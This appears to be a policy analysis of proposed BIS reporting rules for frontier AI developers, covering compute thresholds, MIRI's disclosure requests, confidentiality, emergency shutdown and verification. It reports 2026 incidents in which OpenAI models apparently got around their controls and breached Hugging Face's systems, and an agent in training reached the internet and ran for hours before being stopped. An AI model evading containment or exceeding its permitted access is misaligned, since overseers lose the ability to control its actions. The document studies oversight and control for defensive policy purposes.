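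BIS's definition has aged better here than Heim and Koessler's advice. They recommended counting only pre-training, and expected post-training to bring incremental improvements that would not let a model skip several generations. BIS counted reinforcement learning as training, so its threshold could capture a model that gained most of its ability that way. But BIS did not say whether pre-training and reinforcement learning form one run. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if BIS added the two together.

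### The pressure to raise the threshold

Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but bigger training runs are a reason to raise it if an agency wants to hear from only a few companies. BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow, and wrote in the Federal Register notice that its updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". That means BIS was considering raising the threshold while MIRI was arguing for lowering it.

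In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, and the largest known models were between 10^25 and 10^26. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, or about 20-fold over 26 months. A developer that trained a model with 10^25 operations in October 2024 and kept up with that trend would now be using 2 × 10^26. On these assumptions, every company at the 2024 frontier would have crossed the threshold by December 2026. This is a projection, and the quarterly reports that would have supplied an actual count of models never began.

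BIS justified its rule partly on the ground that only "well-resourced technology companies" could reach the threshold. It could not have said this if it had fully followed MIRI's reasoning. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and earlier experiments and using an optimistic assumption about rental prices. The computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. If that continued, the same run would now cost about $34 million, and a run at the adjusted threshold of 1.05 × 10^25 would cost less than $4 million.

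The dispute is about what the threshold is for. If BIS wants to know about every model above some level of danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to watch the most advanced models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, the threshold should rise as the largest runs grow. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that would rise automatically by staying a factor of ten below the largest run to date. They add two reasons for raising it that are unrelated to burden. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly safe, and society may get better at defending itself.

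MIRI's stated concern about rapid future advances fits the second purpose at least as well as the first, but its argument for lower thresholds supports only the first. MIRI could have asked BIS for two tiers. Runs near the frontier would get the full set of questions, and runs above a lower threshold that falls over time would need only a short notice, so a small company would have to send the government little more than an email.

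### Alternatives to training compute

MIRI's claim that nothing better was available was sound in 2024. Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. They also discussed Hooker, a critic who doubted that compute tracks risk at all well and expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Their answer was to use compute only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the hardware supplier can check it without seeing how the model works. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold and use the results to decide on any safety measures.

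A crude measure does less harm in a reporting rule than in a ban. If BIS's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to answer some questions, which takes time but does not stop the project. Capability tests, which the government now uses under Executive Order 14409, are closer to what regulators care about. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so BIS could not have used these tests to get its six months' notice.

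OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed a measure that might come closer to meeting MIRI's condition. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI published its losses, proposes loss as a common measure for the industry's safety standards. Unlike compute, loss already reflects better methods, so a threshold based on it would not need to fall every time efficiency improved. If a developer trains the same model with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same.

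A trigger based on pre-training loss would still miss much of what MIRI worried about. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarizes Anthropic's concern, a limit on this loss would therefore push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Mowshowitz adds that losses from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into pieces. Developers can forecast a planned model's loss, but outsiders would find that forecast much harder to check than a count of chips and days. Compute remains the better trigger for advance notice. Loss would be more useful after training, as one of the facts BIS collects to decide whether its compute threshold is still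 right.

Another option is to stop attaching the duty to particular training runs. The 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover developers instead of individual models. Once a company qualified, it would be covered whether its next advance came from a huge training run, a cheap round of fine-tuning or more inference compute. That would address most of the problems MIRI listed, and regulators wouldn't have to argue over where one run ends and the next begins. Lawmakers would still need a test for which developers to cover, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for cyberattacks might be too small to meet it.

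## What developers should disclose and who may see it

The Federal Register notice lists four topics for the questions BIS would have sent after each notification: how companies train dual-use foundation models, who holds the model weights, how the models perform in red-team tests, and other matters of safety or national security. MIRI proposed a fifth topic, on computing clusters, along with 31 requests BIS could make and a system for deciding who could see the answers.

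### A separate topic for clusters

The first three topics all concern dual-use foundation models, so they are poorly suited to a company that owns a large cluster but trains no such model. For example, a company that builds a cluster above the reporting threshold and rents all of it to an AI developer would have to notify BIS, but it would have no training plans or red-team results to describe. The fourth topic ends with "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which might cover the cluster if BIS considered it a concern.

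Biden's order required Commerce to collect the location and total computing power of every large cluster. BIS repeated that requirement in the preamble but put neither item in its list of topics, which looks like an oversight. MIRI asked for a new topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters.

BIS could have asked about all this without the amendment, because its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the listed topics. The amendment would have required BIS to ask, so later officials could not have dropped the subject without changing the rule, and owners would have known in advance which records to keep. But BIS would still have had to ask the company in the example about models it does not train. Separate lists of topics for developers and cluster owners would have been simpler.

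### Clusters and their customers

MIRI's 31 main requests, many with more specific items beneath them, fall into seven groups.

| Group | Main requests | What the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster location and usage | 6 | Location, capacity and chips; planned expansion; power use; large customers; hardware sales and disposals; main uses |
| Cluster security | 4 | Certifications; other protections; who has access; monitoring and logging of users |
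| Cluster emergencies | 1 | The response protocol, including how to shut the cluster down |
| Development practices | 4 | Specialized fine-tuning; practices that might bring rapid gains; new training methods; unpublished breakthroughs |
| Model capabilities | 4 | Advances relevant to national security; use of AI in the company's own AI research; dangerous-capability results; internal forecasts |
| Developer security | 8 | Certifications; other protections; access to weights and algorithmic secrets; separation of information between teams; staff vetting and exit procedures; recent incidents; safeguards against transfers abroad; staff who recently left |
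| Developer emergencies | 4 | Shutdown protocols; who decides and by what criteria; drills; whom the company would notify |

MIRI wanted the information on location and usage so that BIS could identify critical infrastructure, anticipate future developments and watch for risky practices. BIS could also check the other answers against the reported power use. A cluster of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2024, would need about 100,000 chips to reach the threshold, at roughly 10^15 operations per second each. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. If an owner reported the same power use but half as many chips, BIS would have reason to question the report.

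MIRI's most demanding request was that cloud providers give BIS "Know Your Customer" data, which establishes who a client is, for anyone buying a significant amount of compute. MIRI included clients below the reporting threshold because their purchases might be attempts to get around the rule. For example, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into three stages at three providers, each of which would see only 4 × 10^25. An American developer would still have to report the run. The providers' records would matter if it failed to, or if the customer was a foreign company outside the rule. MIRI did not define a "significant" purchase, and BIS would have needed a figure low enough to catch the divided run but high enough to exclude ordinary cloud customers.

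MIRI also wanted to know how much of each cluster's work was training and how much was inference. It acknowledged that providers would have to learn what their customers were doing, which many customers would resist. Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, and OpenAI counts this as inference even though it is part of training.

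### Research, test results and staff

On development practices, MIRI was concerned that important advances increasingly happen inside companies and stay unpublished. It proposed asking companies about fine-tuning for purposes such as cybersecurity or biology, which would reveal some work below the compute threshold, though only at companies that already report. It also proposed asking about new methods, such as rewarding models for completing long tasks, and about breakthroughs well beyond publicly known capabilities. BIS could use the answers to keep its thresholds up to date.

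For that purpose, BIS would need to know how large an improvement is but not how to reproduce it. A company could report that a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, without describing the method. MIRI did not make this distinction, although its own worries about theft are a good reason to make it.

The case for asking developers about unreleased models has grown stronger since July 2026, when OpenAI models got around their controls and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A government that examines models only shortly before release would not have examined this one.

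MIRI's questions about capabilities cover current and expected models. Companies would give BIS test results on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous replication, long tasks, AI research, military research and manipulation. They would also report how they used AI to speed up their own research, a subject ARI later proposed including in quarterly disclosures.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) is more precise about tests. METR named particular benchmarks and asked for the conditions behind some scores, such as how long a model had and what tools it used. Without those details, BIS could not compare two companies' results. METR also pointed out a drafting problem in the rule, which mentions measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests, even though a higher score on a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons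 means the model is more dangerous.

Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, asked for raw data as well as averages. A test with 100 biologists might find that a model improves their work on a weapon by 10% on average. Ten of them may still have found a way to get 20%, and a government worried about a single attack needs to know about them.

MIRI asked for any forecasts companies had already made of future capabilities. Palisade Research, another AI safety nonprofit, wanted BIS to require each company to estimate when it or its rivals would build models with specific dangerous capabilities. BIS could then compare the answers, and a company could not avoid the question by never writing a forecast down.

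The largest group of requests concerns developers' security. MIRI wanted to know how easily a foreign state or an insider could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, its term for unpublished training insights. Companies would describe who has access, how they screen new employees, what happens when people leave, and any recent break-ins or near misses. They would also provide "details on employees who have recently left", especially those who had handled sensitive information. MIRI did not say whether those details would include names.

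### Shutting down in an emergency

MIRI wanted cluster owners to report where and how they could shut down their machines completely, and who could give the order. It wanted developers to report who could halt a project, by what criteria, whether they rehearsed doing so, and whom they would tell. It wanted companies to be ready for fires and security breaches, and able to stop "critically dangerous AI development or deployment". It said the questions might encourage companies without good protocols to write good ones.

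MIRI cited a data-center fire in France as evidence that shutdown can be slow, because it took three hours to turn off the electricity without a universal cut-off. The fire, at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site in March 2021, began at about 12:35 a.m., according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*. In the fire service's account, quoted on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, the electricity supplier arrived at 1:20 and disconnected the site at 3:28. MIRI's figure is therefore about right if counted from the start of the fire. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* gives two hours, which matches the time between the supplier's arrival and the disconnection.

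The site had no cut-off, and its backup generators started automatically while the building burned. Some equipment still carried current after the supplier had disconnected the site. Engineers design data centers to keep running when the power fails, which makes them harder to shut down deliberately.

A developer can usually stop a program without cutting the power, so an incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026 is closer to what MIRI had in mind. An AI agent in training reached the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Employees ended it manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

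OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards, which include a central stop system for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system doesn't depend on individual researchers building a stop function into their programs.

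This is a much better answer to MIRI's question about how a company would stop a model than OpenAI could have given in September. But the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to intervene, so the system doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. It also works by stopping inference, so BIS would still need to ask how OpenAI would stop a pre-training run, which can last months without the model producing anything.

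OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly answers MIRI's questions about authority and criteria. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, for instance by carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July breach, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported doubts about whether OpenAI had followed this rule.

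Drills might expose such problems early. MIRI noted that OpenAI's original framework had called for safety drills at least once a year. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break out of their containment. This tests the barriers well but gives managers no practice at deciding to stop a project.

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) was wary of this line of questioning. It told BIS that asking whether a company had the right safety measures would often be better than focusing on "the concept of a 'pause'". MIRI's questions are about what happens when those measures fail, as they did at OpenAI.

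Some politicians have since gone further than MIRI. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, Stan reports. In September, California's governor told state officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Experts doubt one switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centers, some of which their developers may not control. An official ordering a slowdown or shutdown would need much of the information MIRI wanted BIS to collect, starting with where the machines are and who can turn them off.

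### Who may see the answers

MIRI agreed with BIS that the information was extremely sensitive, but argued that this was no excuse for insufficient reporting or oversight. It proposed three tiers of confidentiality. The highest would cover algorithmic secrets, which MIRI compared to weapons designs, along with the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details. The middle tier would cover material, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, that BIS could share with particular agencies or trusted partners but not publish. The lowest would cover general information that could do little harm if made public.

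MIRI sorted information by subject, but the level of detail matters at least as much. It put cybersecurity measures in the highest tier, yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to satisfy California and EU rules, lists encryption, access controls and approval by several people among the company's protections for unreleased weights. A thief would learn little from that list compared with a diagram of the same system.

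The Defense Production Act bans publishing or disclosing any survey information, without dividing it into tiers, unless the President makes an exception. MIRI did not discuss how its proposal would fit this restriction.

In its main example, MIRI wanted BIS to share test results with the US AI Safety Institute, and this would probably be allowed. The institute was then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department, and sharing results within one department is arguably not disclosure. BIS also has long experience giving at least the findings of its surveys to the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies that request the surveys. Without the President's determination, it would be much harder to justify sharing a company's results with a "trusted partner" outside government or publishing anything from the lowest tier, however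 harmless.

*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested how sharing might work. BIS would write criteria for who should receive which information, and could mark groups of reports for particular recipients over a set period. More ambitiously, it could become a clearing house that sorts urgent safety information and passes it on. The criteria would have to comply with the same law.

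Companies also had a more basic worry about BIS's plan to collect quarterly notifications by email. METR proposed end-to-end encryption. BIS would publish a key that anyone could use to lock a message, and only BIS would hold the matching key to open it. SIIA thought sensitive information shouldn't be emailed at all and suggested a secure portal. It pointed out that if a company emails an encrypted file and then emails the password, anyone who breaks into the inbox has both. METR's method avoids that problem because no password is sent, but BIS would still need to protect the reports after opening them. A portal is the better choice for the detailed answers, and BIS had left open how companies would submit those.

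SIIA also asked whether the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. They probably would be, because the Act exempts information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, but BIS could easily have clarified this.

### The case for asking less

BIS's estimate of the total work involved comes to about 83 hours a quarter per company if divided among 15 companies. A company that had to answer all 31 of MIRI's requests every quarter would have less than three hours for each. If the same total were divided among only five companies, each would have about eight hours per request. Eight hours is plenty for listing security certifications but far too little for reporting a full set of dangerous-capability results, even if the company has already run the tests.

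SIIA said its members' experience showed that BIS's estimate of the reporting burden, which did not include MIRI's questions, was already too low. Some of MIRI's questions about clusters and developers overlap, and not every answer would change each quarter. Developers would therefore have fewer than 31 new answers to give every three months, but the burden would still far exceed BIS's estimate.

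SIIA's better argument is that too much information could make the reports less useful. BIS would need people who could tell a serious security weakness from a routine one, and MIRI itself urged the agency to make sure it had that expertise. Palisade Research suggested a short summary form for readers without technical training. The form would help officials find the important answers but would not reduce the work of producing them.

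Collecting everything in one place also creates a target, because a spy who broke into BIS could learn where up to 15 companies kept their most valuable models, how they protected them and what they had discovered. MIRI recognized this danger and proposed strong protection for the most sensitive tier. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only what it needed for national defense, which is safer because a breach would expose less. For shutdown procedures, BIS might need to know who can order a halt and how long it takes, but it could inspect the wiring plans on site instead of collecting them.

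Some of the requests are also hard to justify under a statute about industrial capacity. Cluster locations and computing power are easy to defend as facts about what American industry can do. BIS surveys routinely cover employment, so the number of people leaving with knowledge of model weights might qualify too, but a list of their names seems closer to counterintelligence. Emergency shutdown plans are partly relevant, since a data center that can survive a fire makes the industrial base more reliable. The question of when a company would abandon a dangerous project is harder to connect to defense supply, although BIS's fourth topic gives MIRI some support because it mentions safety and national security risks.

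### Checking what companies report

MIRI's requests mostly depend on companies describing themselves honestly. The Defense Production Act allows inspections and sworn testimony, but MIRI did not propose using either. Other commenters suggested ways to discover what a company had omitted.

Chaudhry proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chip makers would report large sales and the buyers, data centers would report the chips they held, and owners would report resales. BIS could then compare three sets of records for the same chips. Within a year, sellers would also have to verify locations electronically. A server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. This could show that a chip is on the wrong continent, but would not by itself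 identify the building.

A registry would work well for finding missing hardware, but it wouldn't reveal a missing test result. To address this gap, Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS without going through their employer. This would help if a company lied, or if its researchers honestly disagreed about what a test meant and only one view reached the official report. IAPS proposed a voluntary channel that would also be open to third parties, possibly including outside evaluators who had tested a model.

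Palisade Research made the most extensive proposal, under which companies would confirm that their nondisclosure agreements did not stop employees from contacting BIS, and BIS would choose staff from several teams to interview every quarter. The interviews would reach people who knew something important but would never volunteer it. They would also add to the burden and put more secrets in the agency's files.

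MIRI's comment treats employees mainly as a security risk, and says companies should vet them when they join and keep track of them after they leave. But employees may also be the best source on whether a company's report is complete. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now allows any employee to propose an incident for public disclosure, but if colleagues disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.
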